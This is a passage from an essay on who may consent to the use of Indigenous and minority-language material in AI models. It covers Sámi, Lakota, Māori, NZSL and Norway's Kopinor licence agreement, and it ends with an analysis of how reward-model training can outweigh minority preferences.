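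Requiring all three Sámi parliaments to agree would let any one of them block a tool that the other two wanted. It would be better for each parliament to decide on the use of material from its own country, as each already deals with its own government. A refusal in Finland would keep recordings made there out of the model but would not affect those made in Norway.

This does not help with decisions about the language itself, such as which of two new words a model should use. The three Sámi parliaments jointly run Sámi Giellagáldu, which sets norms for the written languages, and a builder could follow its advice. Quechua speakers have no such body across Peru, Bolivia and Ecuador, so a builder there would have to ask country by country or community by community.

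### Who may vote in Finland's Sámi elections

An elected body's consent depends on who may vote for it, which people in Finland have argued about for thirty years. Under a 1995 act, people could register to vote for Finland's Sámi Parliament if they considered themselves Sámi and they, a parent or a grandparent had learned Sámi as a first language. They could also qualify through an ancestor whom old land, tax or population records described as a "Lapp". Faktalavvu's *A Small Guide to the Sámi Definition in Finland* (2018) calls this second route a loophole, because a person recorded as a Lapp was not necessarily Sámi. The Saami Council says that tax officials also used the term for Finns and settlers.

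The Sámi Parliament opposed the rule from the beginning and turned down many applicants. Finland's Supreme Administrative Court overruled it and in 2015 added 93 people to the electoral roll. According to the Sámi Parliament, its own bodies did not recognise these people as members of the community. They were a small share of an electorate of several thousand, but many more people with similar ancestry could have applied. International IDEA's *Finland* (2025) reports that in 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Finland had violated the rights of Sámi representatives by not allowing the Sámi Parliament to define eligibility for itself.

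Finland's national parliament changed the law in June 2025, by 150 votes to 27. The reform bases eligibility on language and creates an independent appeals board. The Sámi Parliament had approved the text in 2022 by 15 votes to 3, with one blank vote.

Before the reform passed, The Barents Observer's *Sámi Parliament repeat election started* reported a survey of candidates in which 18 supported it, seven opposed it and four took neither side. One opponent, Riihitammela, said that removing the Lapp rule would discriminate against thousands of Sámi people. A language test does seem hard on families who gave up Sámi early under state pressure, since the children of those who suffered most may now fail it. The proposal eased this by extending the test to great-grandparents. The Saami Council criticised that extension because it did not, in the Council's view, ensure a living connection to the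 culture.

If a Finnish ministry had asked the Sámi Parliament to approve a national model in 2016, the state could have influenced a close vote on its own request, because one of its courts had just decided who some of the parliament's voters were. Leaving the electoral roll entirely to those already on it would create a different risk, because they could exclude people who would vote against them. An independent appeals board is a reasonable compromise if the ministry requesting the data does not choose its members.

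Eye on the Arctic's *Finland's Sámi Parliament Act reform clears key hurdle* explains that, under the reform, registration on the electoral roll determines who may vote and stand for election, not who is Sámi. Someone who does not qualify for the roll has no say in the Parliament's decision about a model, but the model's developer must still ask her about using recordings of her family.

### The woman whom Canada's law removed

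Sandra Lovelace was born a Maliseet Indian on the Tobique Reserve in New Brunswick. In 1970 she married a man who was not Indian, and under Canada's Indian Act she lost her Indian status and her right to live on the reserve. A Maliseet man who married a non-Indian woman kept both. After her marriage ended, Lovelace wanted to move back to the reserve.

Canada admitted that the law needed reform but defended the rule before the UN Human Rights Committee, saying that traditional claims followed the father's line and that reserve land needed protection from non-Indian men. In *Lovelace v. Canada* (1981), the Committee found that Canada had violated Article 27, because Lovelace had no community outside Tobique where she could share her culture and language. The Committee also said that people who were born and brought up on a reserve, have kept their ties and want to maintain them normally belong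 to the minority, whether or not they are on a register.

Canada changed the rule in 1985. Until then, a band council could be properly elected even though people in Lovelace's position had no vote. If such a council had agreed to let a university use Maliseet recordings, she would have had no part in the decision, even if the recordings were of her mother.

Some exclusions can still be justified. In *Kitok v. Sweden* (1988), a Sámi man sought to regain his membership in a reindeer-herding village. The same Committee accepted the restriction because Sweden needed to limit the number of herders to protect the herding community as a whole, and he could still keep some reindeer. Voting on language data doesn't use up a limited resource like pasture, so a community has much less reason to exclude people from the vote.

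### Protecting a group and restricting its members

In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes external protections, which shield a group from decisions by the wider society, from internal restrictions, which a group imposes on its own members in the name of tradition or solidarity. He argues that liberals should support external protections where they make groups more equal and should generally reject internal restrictions that take away members' basic liberties.

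A rule that a ministry must ask the Sámi Parliament before it trains a model on restricted recordings is an external protection, while a rule that a Sámi poet may not license her own poems is an internal restriction. The same rule can be both. If a council has to approve every sale of recordings to outsiders, it can stop a company from buying up recordings of the language cheaply, but it can also stop an elder from selling her own life story.

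The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin thought Kymlicka's distinction missed most of what happens to women. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), she argued that many cultures control women mainly at home, through upbringing and unwritten expectations. A group with no formal restrictions may therefore pass Kymlicka's test even if its women have little real freedom to disagree. She also observed that a group's spokespeople tend to be its older men, and wanted women, especially young women, to take part in negotiations over group rights.

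Her point about negotiators applies to consent. In many Aboriginal Australian communities, women keep some ceremonies and knowledge secret from men. A council of men could not give informed consent to the use of that knowledge, because they are not supposed to know it.

Kymlicka replied that he agreed with much of this and that internal restrictions include informal ones. Azizah al-Hibri, a law professor, objected that Okin judged other cultures from the outside and overlooked women who were already changing them from within. Chandran Kukathas has argued that a liberal state should mostly leave groups alone so long as members are free to leave. The freedom to leave is a weak safeguard for data, since a woman who leaves her community cannot take her grandmother's recordings out of its archive.

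Ayelet Shachar's *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001) offers model builders a more useful answer. It proposes dividing authority over a disputed matter between the group and the state, so that neither controls all of it and members can turn to one if the other fails them. For a recording, the speaker could control the use of her voice and life story, while the group controlled the use of her description of a ceremony.

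### Standing Rock and the speakers who signed

The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe's case against the Lakota Language Consortium, which publishes Lakota dictionaries and textbooks, depends on whether speakers could make their own agreements. The tribe bases its claims on contracts and on its 2015 Cultural Resource Code. Under the code, cultural resources found on tribal land belong to the tribe, and nobody may buy or sell them on the reservation. The definition covers pottery, graves and buildings, and it "may include" intangible resources that represent the Lakota and Dakota language, oral history and oral knowledge.

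*Motion to Dismiss* (LaPlante and Nelson, 2026), by the consortium's lawyers, presents their client's view of the speakers' side. Ten releases attached to the tribe's complaint give the consortium "unrestricted permission to copyright and/or use, and/or publish" recordings of the people who signed. According to the complaint, an agreement that Delores Taken Alive signed paid elders up to $50 an hour. The lawyers argue that if the tribe's reading of the code were right, members would need the council's permission to sell a written version of a traditional story or dub a film into Lakota. For intangible works, they want the court to limit the code to those the tribe already owns on other grounds, such as recordings its own staff made.

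They also argue that the contract claims were filed after tribal law's six-year limit and that the code cannot apply to anything before 2015. If the tribal court accepts those arguments, it could dismiss much of the case without deciding who may consent for the Lakota language. No ruling is known.

The tribe is suing a company, not its elders, and the case began after a speaker's grandson complained, so this is not simply a council silencing individual speakers. The releases show that elders agreed to let the consortium use their recordings, but not what they would have thought of its later copyright claims. The earliest release quoted, from 2007, allows use for "any other lawful purpose". A developer could read that as permission to train a language model, but similarly open-ended wording caused trouble with the Havasupai blood samples.

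The tribe's view has also changed over time. Hauff's *Beyond Numbers, Colors, and Animals* recounts that Standing Rock began working to improve language teaching in 2006, which included making classroom materials with the consortium. By 2022 the council had banned the consortium. A builder who had the council's approval in 2006 would have been wrong to assume that it would last.

Other Lakota institutions disagree too. In 2023 the consortium filed an ethics complaint against Ray Taken Alive and his wife. Schafer reports that nine tribes wrote letters supporting the couple and South Dakota's education authorities let them keep their teaching licences. The Oglala Sioux Tribe, which has supported the consortium, did not write one. Lakota is spoken on several reservations, so Standing Rock cannot consent or refuse for all of them.

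Kymlicka's distinction suggests a rule that binds outside collectors but not the tribe's own members. The tribe has a good case for regulating outside organisations that come onto the reservation to collect recordings, much as many tribal nations require researchers to get a permit, but a weaker case for owning everything its members say in Lakota. Such a rule could require fair pay, a copy for the tribe and a limit on later uses, while leaving an elder free to publish her memoirs. The consortium says it sent the tribe all 12 disputed recordings in October 2022, with a permanent free licence. This gives the tribe access but does not let it stop the consortium from licensing the same recordings to someone else.

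Anyone building a national model who wants to use these recordings should therefore seek permission from the speakers or their families, the tribe, and the consortium, which holds the copyright. Permission from the consortium alone would be the easiest to get, but it would resolve the fewest questions about consent.

### A dispersed minority with no assembly

Deaf people who use New Zealand Sign Language (NZSL) live all over the country, usually in hearing families, and have no territory or elected assembly. The NZSL Board, which advises the government, comes closest to representing them, but signers did not elect it. *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language* (Dalton-Reedy, 2026) reports the board's call for more Deaf people, including Deaf Māori, to help develop AI. The board's chair, Catherine Greenwood, warned that errors could be very risky in health care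 and in court. She wanted people who learn to sign from AI to ask whether Deaf people had been involved and whether the signs were right.

There are good reasons to hear the board, but its approval would be hard to treat as consent from every signer. Deaf Māori could object that a panel of mostly other signers had decided for them. The lack of an assembly matters less for recordings, because a sign-language model learns from video showing signers' faces and hands, so the builder can find those people and ask each of them. The builder can also pay Deaf testers and let them delay a release that gets medical signs wrong.

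A ministry that wants a more representative answer could help sign language users elect a representative body. Norway's Sámi electoral roll shows that voters need not live in one region. But an election held because a ministry needs consent will look like a way to get it, so the body should exist for other purposes and be free to ignore the model.

Until such a body exists, permission from individual signers and advice from the board may be enough for a tool that translates public health notices.

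### When the state appoints or jails the leaders

A state can remove or replace the people who might speak for a community. In 1995 the Dalai Lama recognised a six-year-old boy as the Panchen Lama, one of the most senior figures in Tibetan Buddhism. Chinese authorities took the boy away and installed another. Rahile Dawut, an anthropologist who spent years recording Uyghur folklore, would have been an obvious person to ask about an archive of Uyghur stories, but she disappeared in 2017. The Dui Hua Foundation, an American human rights group, reported in 2023 that she was serving a life sentence for endangering state security.

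Chinese institutions have built language models for minority languages, including Tibetan and Uyghur, and could easily get official minority representatives to approve them. Approval is evidence of consent only if it is more likely when people agree than when they object. Representatives who would lose their posts or their freedom for refusing will say yes whether they agree or object, so their approval is not evidence of consent.

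A refusal also may not reflect what the community wants. Officials who want children to use only the majority language may say that the community doesn't want its own language in a model.

Exiles can speak more freely than people at home, but most people at home had no chance to choose them and may want different things. Exiles can still warn developers about particular dangers. Software that recognises Uyghur speech, for example, could help patients use a clinic, but it could also help the police listen to their telephone calls. If a community cannot answer freely, a foreign developer should probably avoid private recordings and voices that could identify anyone, use only published text, and build only tools with little use for surveillance.

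A body's consent can be meaningful even if the state funds it. Norway funds its Sámi Parliament, but since 2019 most of that money has come through a single budget item, which leaves the Parliament freer to set its own priorities. The useful test is whether a body could refuse the project without losing its office, its budget or its members' liberty.

### A Māori voice and its three tribes

A project at the University of Waikato in New Zealand is an example of asking more than one party for consent. Te Taka Keegan, a Māori computer scientist, and his student Kingsley Eng built a synthetic Māori voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. They recorded 7 hours and 45 minutes of usable speech from one woman, the translator and teacher Ngaringi Katipa. When 68 fluent speakers heard recordings of her and of the software, they told them apart only 65 per cent of the time.

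Katipa had agreed to the project and the team paid her. University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) explains that the money came from Google as an unrestricted gift. Keegan thought that families, sub-tribes and tribes also had a say, because her way of speaking came from a community. In 1News' *'What is real?'* (2025), he said the team needed to meet three *iwi*, or tribes (Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa), to discuss how to protect the voice for her children and later generations. He preferred to ask who the voice's guardian was rather than who owned it.

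The speaker's legal right to her voice is unclear. Keegan told 1News that she legally gives up her right to it, but he later said that under ordinary intellectual property rules the voice belongs to her. Either way, the tribes would have no automatic claim.

In September 2025 the university expected the voice to be ready in a couple of months. The following February, *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026) described it as close to public release. By May 2026 it was ready for use, but Keegan had not released the model publicly and was still talking to the three tribes. He wanted them, rather than the university, to hold guardianship. A Wellington company had donated a year of web hosting and computing, so the team could run the voice without giving anyone a copy.

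The tribes have more control here than most communities get, but the team recorded Katipa and trained the voice before settling the tribes' role. The tribes can therefore influence the voice's release and use, but they could not have refused the training. That seems acceptable for one consenting adult who read prepared sentences, but it would be harder to defend for an archive of tribal stories. The delay also means that young people who could be hearing their own dialect are still waiting.

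Keegan hopes that other tribes will make their own voices and, eventually, their own language models. New Zealand has more than 100 iwi with their own dialects, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. A state that wanted a single national voice for Māori would have to decide whether three tribes could consent for one dialect while the other tribes decided for the remaining dialects.

### A rule for layered consent

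No single party in these examples could have given all the permission that a builder needed. A sensible rule is to ask each party about the interest it actually holds and to treat none of them as a substitute for another. For an Indigenous people, it might look like this:

| What the builder wants to use or do | Whose agreement it needs | Whom it should also consult |
|---|---|---|
| Published official documents | The public body that issued them, where its permission is legally required | The representative body |
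| A speaker's ordinary conversation or life story | The speaker, or her heirs | The representative body |
| A story, song or practice with known guardians | The speaker or her heirs, and the guardians | The representative body and language experts |
| Restricted knowledge in a model with open weights | The speaker or her heirs, the guardians, and the representative body | Members whom the body may not represent well, such as women or speakers of a smaller dialect |
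| A model that writes in the language, trained only on material that its holders have cleared | No further collective agreement | The representative body, language experts and ordinary speakers, before release |

An archive or publisher must also give any permission that copyright or its own contracts require. A national minority's representative body would normally have a consultative role throughout, unless national law gave it more authority. If a representative body does not exist or cannot safely refuse, the state should not sign in its place. The builder should record that layer as missing and leave out material that depends on it.

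The weakness of this rule is that each added layer gives another party the power to refuse. If four parties decide independently and each has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all four agree is about 66 per cent (0.9⁴). With eight parties it is about 43 per cent. Real parties talk to one another, so their answers are not independent, but adding parties still makes unanimous agreement less likely. The legal scholar Michael Heller called the general problem the tragedy of the anticommons, in which a resource may go unused because too many people can exclude others from it, even if most of them would benefit from using it.

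A builder can avoid much of this by letting a refusal remove only the refuser's own material. If an archive holds recordings from 100 families, each 90 per cent likely to agree, a project that needs all of them has about a one in 38,000 chance of going ahead. If each family decides only for itself, the builder can expect to use about 90 collections. This also stops one family from gaining leverage by withholding its recordings to block the use of everyone else's.

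Letting each part of a community decide for itself does not work for restricted knowledge that several guardians share, or for the release of a model's weights, which cannot be limited to the members who agree. If everyone must agree, a few people could block what most want. Such a veto is easier to justify for an open release, which nobody can undo, than for a model on a server that its guardians could switch off. But blocking even an open release can do harm. Many small languages have only a few elderly fluent speakers left to record new material and correct a model's mistakes, and they may die before a ten-year negotiation ends.

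## Norway's collective licence and the Sámi languages

Norway's National Library signed a single contract with Kopinor, which licenses copying on behalf of authors and publishers, rather than asking thousands of writers one by one. Eight months later, the library released models trained on Norwegian newspapers. The government had also asked it for models in the Sámi languages, but none of the new models was for Sámi.

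### The library's task and the August launch

The library's task covers the Sámi languages as well as Bokmål and Nynorsk, the two written forms of Norwegian. The launch on 10 August 2026 covered only the two Norwegian forms, according to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*. The culture and digitalisation ministers attended, and *Norsk KI-modell skal slåss mot tek-gigantene* (Aas and Larsen, 2026) reports that both agreed with the national librarian that it was a historic day.

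The scarcity of Sámi text was a practical reason to start with Norwegian. Agenda Kaupang's *Fra ord til økosystem* (2025), a study for the digitalisation ministry, lists it, along with the small amount of Nynorsk text, among the obstacles to building national models. The study also describes the government's planned AI infrastructure as including models trained on Sámi as well as Norwegian content.

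The government has not asked the library for models in Kven, the other national minority languages or Norwegian Sign Language. *Tildelingsbrev 2026* (2026), the letter that sets the library's aims for the year, does repeat the government's promise to strengthen these languages along with Sámi.

The library wanted newspapers because it had evidence that they improve language models. In the Mímir project, it and two universities trained and evaluated 17 models of 7 billion parameters each. Sigma2, the company that supplied the computing power, reports in *Mímir* (2025) that copyrighted newspapers and books improved the models significantly, especially on tasks that need factual accuracy or rich language. Those results are for Norwegian, so they don't show how much protected Sámi text would help a Sámi model.

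### What Kopinor and the library agreed

The government had asked the library to try to reach agreements with rights holders before publishing any models, as Nasjonalbiblioteket's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026) explains. The result was Kopinor's *Avtale om bruk av opphavsrettslig beskyttet materiale i trening av norske språkmodeller*, which the two sides signed on 19 December 2025. Kopinor has also published it in English as *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026). Its main terms are these:

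| Subject | What the agreement provides |
|---|---|
| Text covered | Copyrighted newspaper text published in Norway, except the most recent year |
| Text excluded | Pictures, sound and video; trade journals, magazines and weeklies; anything a rights holder has withdrawn |
| Models excluded | Specialised models that can deliver media or news services |
| Payment | 45 million kroner for 2026, then the same sum each year adjusted for inflation |
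| Selection | The library decides which publications to use for which model |
| Training text | Rights holders keep their rights in it, and the library may not pass it on to others without their permission |
| Finished models | The library may release them free of charge under an agreed licence, and rights holders get no ownership of them |
| Opting out | Possible at any time, but only for future training |
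| Misuse | The library must warn users who break the licence and end their licence if they persist |
| Duration | Renewed yearly; neither side can normally leave before 1 January 2028, and leaving does not affect models already released |

The wording of the one-year limit is ambiguous. The National Library of Norway counts it from the date it publishes a model, so the cutoff moves forward with each release. The library releases the models under its own *NB-License* (2026), which adds restrictions on use to a common open-source licence.

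The newspapers negotiated well, securing a yearly payment and preventing the library from building a rival news service out of their articles. Publishers are also exempt from one of the licence's restrictions, but only while they take part, which gives them a reason to stay. If too many leave, the library can end or renegotiate the agreement, because the library accepted it on the condition that the remaining text would be representative in volume, language, genre and period.

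Rights holders can also list articles that the library must remove from its training text, for example because they are defamatory or invade someone's privacy. The library goes through the list every three months. Only rights holders can add to the list, so a Sámi family that objects to an old article about a relative would have to persuade the newspaper to add it.

The agreement does not cover what a model learned before the library began training it. The library can build on a model from elsewhere, and users must then also follow the original model's licence, according to the National Library of Norway's *FAQ on the model license* (2026). The original builder may have scraped Norwegian or Sámi text from the web without asking anyone. CENIA had the same problem when it built Latam-GPT on Llama.

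### How the licence can reach people who never signed it

Kopinor represents the members of its organisations, but many people who have written for newspapers belong to none of them. Under the extended collective licence in Norwegian law, an agreement with a representative organisation also covers rights holders outside it. The library has used such a licence for years to put digitised Norwegian books published up to 2005 online for readers in Norway. Kopinor pays rights holders for the use, and readers normally cannot download or print the books.

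For language models, the extension depends on whether Patentstyret, Norway's industrial property office, approves Kopinor as a representative organisation for this use. Approval would let the library also train on newspaper text by rights holders Kopinor does not represent, whom the permission otherwise excludes. It is unclear whether the office has given its approval. In case the law does not allow the extension, the library and Kopinor have planned to share equally the cost of claims from those rights holders.

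Denmark took a similar step at almost the same time. On 8 December 2025, its culture ministry approved the country's first extended licence for text and data mining and for the use of works in AI, according to Foged (2026) in *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*.

Under an extended licence, as under the Apertus team's opt-out rule, anyone who doesn't object is taken to have consented. The licence is better for writers, though, because they are paid and an organisation negotiates for them. It also avoids the need to trace every contributor, which would be impossible for the freelances who wrote for a local paper in 1974. If one missing signature could exclude a whole archive, the country would have a worse model and the freelances would not be paid.

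The collective licence works less well for a minority within the field. An organisation can represent most people who write for newspapers in Norway but very few of those who write in Lule Sámi. Its approval would reflect what the majority wanted, and Lule Sámi writers who objected would have to learn about the agreement and opt out in time.

### Who signed for Sámi writers

In the preamble, Kopinor and the library refer to broad political agreement on developing models based on Norwegian and Sámi language, history and culture. Kopinor signed on behalf of the members of 23 organisations, none of which is Sámi. The members include publishers, journalists, editors, novelists, composers, photographers, craftspeople and writers of stage revues.

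Sámikopiija, founded in 1992, represents Sámi rights holders in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia. Its members include the Saami Authors' Union, the Saami Publishing and Newspaper Association and the Saami Non-Fiction Writers' and Translators' Association, according to its *Bye-Laws*.

Kopinor already passes on the money for Sámi works to Sámikopiija under a separate agreement, described in Kopinor's *Bilateral agreements*. Sámikopiija's share of Norwegian copying money is 1 per cent. For 2024 this came to about 2.9 million kroner, according to Sámikopiija's *Jahkediedáhus 2025* (2026). After setting aside running costs, Sámikopiija distributed about 2.4 million, and the largest part, 39 per cent, went to publishers and newspapers.

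If the same share applied to the newspaper agreement, Sámi rights holders would receive 450,000 kroner a year. That would be generous for the amount of text, since Sámi makes up far less than 1 per cent of the Norwegian portion of NorwAI's collection. But there is no public sign that the two organisations have agreed on a Sámi share of the AI money.

A right to a share of the money is also different from having given permission, and the agreement does not show that any Sámi organisation considered and approved it. Sámikopiija can authorise another organisation to negotiate for it, so it may have given Kopinor a mandate that the agreement does not mention. Some Sámi writers are probably covered through membership, since a Sámi newspaper in the Norwegian media association or a Sámi reporter in the Norwegian Union of Journalists would be represented by that organisation.

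### The Sámi Parliament's AI policy

After the 2025 election, three groups formed a governing coalition in Norway's Sámi Parliament. They published their platform, *Mánočalbmi-erklæringen* (Norske Samers Riksforbund), in October, two months before Kopinor and the National Library signed their agreement. The coalition wants AI that communicates well in Sámi languages, portrays Sámi culture correctly and benefits all Sámi. It promised to bring a case on Sámi AI, including questions of principle, before the full Parliament. It also invited cooperation with the library, which had received state money to develop Sámi models. Elsewhere, the platform calls for free, prior and informed consent to become part of Norwegian law.

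The coalition therefore wants both the models and a stronger right to refuse. Progress on policy has been slow. The Sámi Parliament (Sametinget) was still hiring someone to work on an AI strategy, according to its report to February 2026. *Sametingsrådets beretning om virksomhet juni 2026* (2026), which covers the period to 20 May, describes the project's aim as developing a strategy. No decision by the full Parliament is known.

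Its spending on Sámi AI has been small. In spring 2026 it gave the Sámi AI Lab 50,000 kroner for translations of Northern Sámi text. The yearly payment for newspaper text is 900 times that amount. The lab and the University of Tartu in Estonia will use the translations to evaluate machine translation and to take part in an international competition. Shared tests like these are useful because benchmarks for how well language models handle Sámi are still largely absent, according to the lab.

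The Sámi Parliament is further ahead in health research, where its expert committee decides on applications for collective Sámi consent. The Parliament reports that the committee dealt with two applications in November 2025 and three in January 2026. There is now also an appeals body. A similar committee could handle requests for Sámi language data, although its members would need different expertise and could not give permission on behalf of copyright holders.

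Until the Parliament has a policy, officials have little information about its terms for a Sámi model. It is fair to criticise the Parliament for this, but the state is still responsible for asking. The library had a ministry's support and spent 2025 recruiting staff for the work, while the Parliament had one project post to fill.

### Who holds the Sámi text

No single institution holds all the text a Sámi model would need. The university in Tromsø and the Sámi Parliament have built the main collection, which has an open part and a closed part. The open part appears to include Sámikopiija's annual report for 2006. The National Library holds its digitised Sámi books and the newspapers.

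These collections overlap, and the same text can come with different conditions in each. The Sámi newspaper *Ávvir*, for example, has contributed to the Tromsø collection, where most writers agreed only to let their texts be used to make language tools. The Kopinor agreement covers newspapers published in Norway and does not exclude any language. If *Ávvir* belongs to the media association, the library may already have permission to train on it. Otherwise, the extended licence could provide that permission once Patentstyret approves Kopinor. Either way, the library could then train a general chatbot on pages that the university holds under narrower terms.

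*Ávvir* could opt out, or the library could follow the Tromsø conditions voluntarily. Otherwise, writers who feel misled may not consider which institution made the promise.

The rule against passing on the training text also affects Sámi developers. A Sámi organisation that wanted to train its own model on the newspapers would first need the rights holders' permission, and a small organisation could find getting it harder than training the model. The library has agreed to help obtain the text once permission is given.

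### Whether the state consulted

The Sámi Act requires authorities to begin consulting while agreement is still a real possibility. No consultation about the library's models is known. The Sámi Parliament (Sametinget) lists no meeting on language with the library from November 2025 to February 2026, the period in which Kopinor and the library signed. Neither of its accounts of the AI project mentions a consultation. Talks may have taken place elsewhere, for instance between the Parliament and a ministry. But in July 2026, Maren Storslett of the Sámi Parliament was still asking in Geneva for the Sámi to be part of the government's AI initiative, which suggests that any earlier talks had not settled the matter.

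The government could reasonably defend the August launch by saying that it had nothing to consult about yet, because a model for Bokmål and Nynorsk cannot spread errors in South Sámi, and anything the agreement takes from Sámi archives is material that copyright law lets the rights holders license. This defence has two weaknesses. First, Norwegian newspapers have written about the Sámi for more than a century, often during the years when the state was trying to assimilate them, and a model trained on those papers can repeat what they printed. Second, the library has now settled how it selects text, what licence it uses and who owns the result, so if it later offers the Sámi Parliament the same terms, the Parliament will be commenting on a finished design.

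The Sámi Parliament sued the state for approving the electrification of a gas plant at Melkøya without what the Parliament considered real consultation. It lost in the district court and appealed, according to its annual report for 2025 (Sametinget, 2026). Suing over a language model would probably be harder, because the Parliament couldn't point to affected reindeer pastures. But no Sámi model has been released, so the state can still consult before making the most important decisions.

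### Is the authors' permission enough?

Copyright holders can permit the library to copy their text, but they have no mandate from the Sámi people to decide whether a state model should write in Sámi, which of the Sámi languages should come first, or how good the model must be before schools use it. The preamble to the agreement criticises global technology companies for building their models largely on the illegal use of protected works. The library has behaved much better by that standard. But copyright law protects authors and publishers, and a developer can comply with it fully without consulting the Sámi people.

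For newspaper articles, though, the rights holders' permission may be enough for training. If the writers and the publisher agree, a collective veto would be hard to justify. Journalists publish articles so that strangers can read, quote and learn from them, and few people would say that a Sámi novelist needs the Sámi Parliament's approval to sell translation rights. Requiring the Parliament's approval for training could even do harm, because newspapers report on the Parliament, and an editor should not need permission from the politicians she covers to license her own archive.

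This reply has limits, even for published text. A newspaper may have printed a personal joik or a family's story that was not the newspaper's to give away. Sámikopiija itself has not treated copyright as sufficient. In *Sámi traditional knowledge as valuable creative work*, an essay for one of its projects, Solbakk argues that traditional knowledge needs protection against unwanted use. The reply is also weaker for writers covered only by the extended licence, because they have not agreed to anything.

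Permission to train on the articles does not settle other decisions about the model, and the newspapers obtained a say in some of these. The agreement bans models that could compete with them, requires the library to act against misuse, and provides for regular meetings to discuss how it is working. A Sámi body could reasonably ask for similar terms, such as tests by speakers before release and a say in the licence for a Sámi model. The newspapers could insist on their terms because the library needed permission to use their copyrighted work. The Sámi Parliament has only a right to be consulted, although a people's interest in what the state does with its language is at least as serious as a publisher's interest in avoiding a rival.

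According to its *Årsmelding 2025* (2026), Kopinor has also agreed with the library on terms for using books in the national models. For Sámi, this may matter more than the newspaper agreement because so much of the written language is in the library's books. Kopinor could ask Sámikopiija to approve the use of Sámi titles, so that Sámi authors decide through their own organisation. The state would still have to consult the Sámi Parliament about the model.

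## Who may set the values a model expresses for a community

Kopinor's contract lets Norway's National Library train models on newspaper articles, but it does not cover how a model should answer someone who asks whether to film a Sámi funeral. For a small community, an outsider usually decides which answers to such questions are good, and that decision affects both its members and everyone who asks about them.

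Whose permission a builder needs depends on what the model does with the values. The model might talk as though it were a member of the community, serve members on their own terms (for example, by planning a lesson the way a Hawaiian teacher would), or teach the nation's values in the community's language. The same tuning methods can produce all three.

### How values get into a model

The simplest method is to train the model to imitate example answers that people, or another model, write for sample questions. If every example about a sick child recommends a clinic and none mentions a healer, the model learns that preference even though nobody wrote it down as a rule.

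Builders can also write principles and have a second model judge which of several answers follows them best. This method is often called constitutional AI. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a written list more easily than the private choices of hired raters.

Another common method uses those private choices. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The builder trains a separate program, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the answers raters prefer, and then trains the main model to produce answers that score well.

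Apertus learned first from examples and then from ratings of answers. For ordinary topics, Hernández-Cano and colleagues used an existing reward model trained on 26 million pairs of answers. For controversial topics, they gave the full Swiss AI Charter to Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model, and asked it to rate each answer from 1 to 9 without an explanation. Qwen then compared the five highest-scoring answers in pairs. Finally, Apertus learned to favour answers that ranked high against ten of its own earlier attempts.

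### What the Swiss charter's survey tested

Much of the charter would suit any country, such as its provisions that the model should use verified facts, refuse harmful requests and admit to being a machine. Article 7, on collective decisions, is more distinctively Swiss. It favours consensus and local solutions, and prefers "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". Many Swiss people would call that common sense, but a preference for gradual change suits groups that are content with how things are. French-speaking separatists in the canton of Bern, who campaigned for decades before they got their own canton, Jura, in 1979, might have found it a poor guide.

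The team recruited its 163 survey respondents through an online panel and a university laboratory, and about 88 per cent passed an attention check. Each read the articles and said how far chatbots should follow them. Agreement was lowest, at 92.6 per cent of those who took a position, for the article that stops the model from acting as a licensed professional. Article 7 got 94.9 per cent, but respondents ranked it among the less important. (The eleven published rates average about 96.4 per cent, slightly below the 97.3 that the team reports.)

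Respondents judged principles, though, whereas Apertus learned from Qwen's ratings of particular answers. People can agree that a chatbot should respect all cultures and still disagree about whether a given answer does. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found a similar gap in nine models that voted on 48 Swiss referenda after reading the official booklets. Their votes were closer to the centre than the left-leaning positions models usually take on abstract political questionnaires.

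Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the judge by having Qwen make a good answer worse step by step and checking whether the judge's scores fell. The test shows that Qwen gives worse answers lower scores, but not that a Romansh speaker would agree with how it ranks two competent answers about Romansh schooling. The team plans to open the charter to wider participation. Romansh organisations could ask to review a sample of the rankings as well as the charter's wording, because the model learned from the rankings.

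### What happens when a minority's preferences go into one pool

Suppose a ministry hires raters in proportion to the population, so that 96 per cent come from the majority and 4 per cent from a minority. One question is whether a guest may film a burial in the minority's tradition. Answer A says yes, if the family agrees. Answer B says no. Majority raters choose A 80 per cent of the time, and minority raters choose B 90 per cent of the time. The share of all choices that go to B is:

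0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.90 = 0.228, or 22.8 per cent

The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns these shares into rewards. The reward for B minus the reward for A equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of B's share to A's share. If the result is negative, training favors A.

| Whose choices count | Share for B | Reward for B minus reward for A |
|---|---|---|
| Majority raters only | 20% | −1.39 |
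| All raters, in proportion to population | 22.8% | −1.22 |
| Both groups, with equal weight | 55% | +0.20 |
| Minority raters only | 90% | +2.20 |

Including the minority moved the difference by only 0.17, and the model still learns A. If preferences stayed the same, minority raters would have to make up about 43 per cent of the pool before B matched A. Although the ministry recruited a fair sample and everyone answered honestly, the people whose burials are at issue had almost no effect on the answer.

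Further training can make this worse. The reward model records that more than a fifth of the choices went to B, but builders usually train the main model to get high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If the model originally gave A and B equally often, it will still give B 22.8 per cent of the time when the penalty has a weight of 1, but only about once in 200,000 answers when the weight is 0.1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this narrowing "preference collapse". It would suppress the views of the minority and also those of the one in five majority raters who agreed with them.

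*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes how training on a single reward can lead to the tyranny of the majority. Pooling the two groups is harmless for many questions, such as whether a recipe is clear. Giving them equal weight is a problem on questions that affect everyone, such as a speed limit, because 4 per cent of the population would count for as much as the other 96. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this choice with an old dispute in political philosophy between maximising total welfare and protecting minorities from harm. A formula can't settle it, so the ministry has to decide which questions belong mainly to the minority, and the burial question is an easy case.

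### What separate rewards and community charters would change

Pluralistic alignment methods aim to make a model represent such disagreement instead of averaging it away. One method is to train a separate reward model for each group. In the burial example, a reward model trained only on minority raters would favour B by 2.20.

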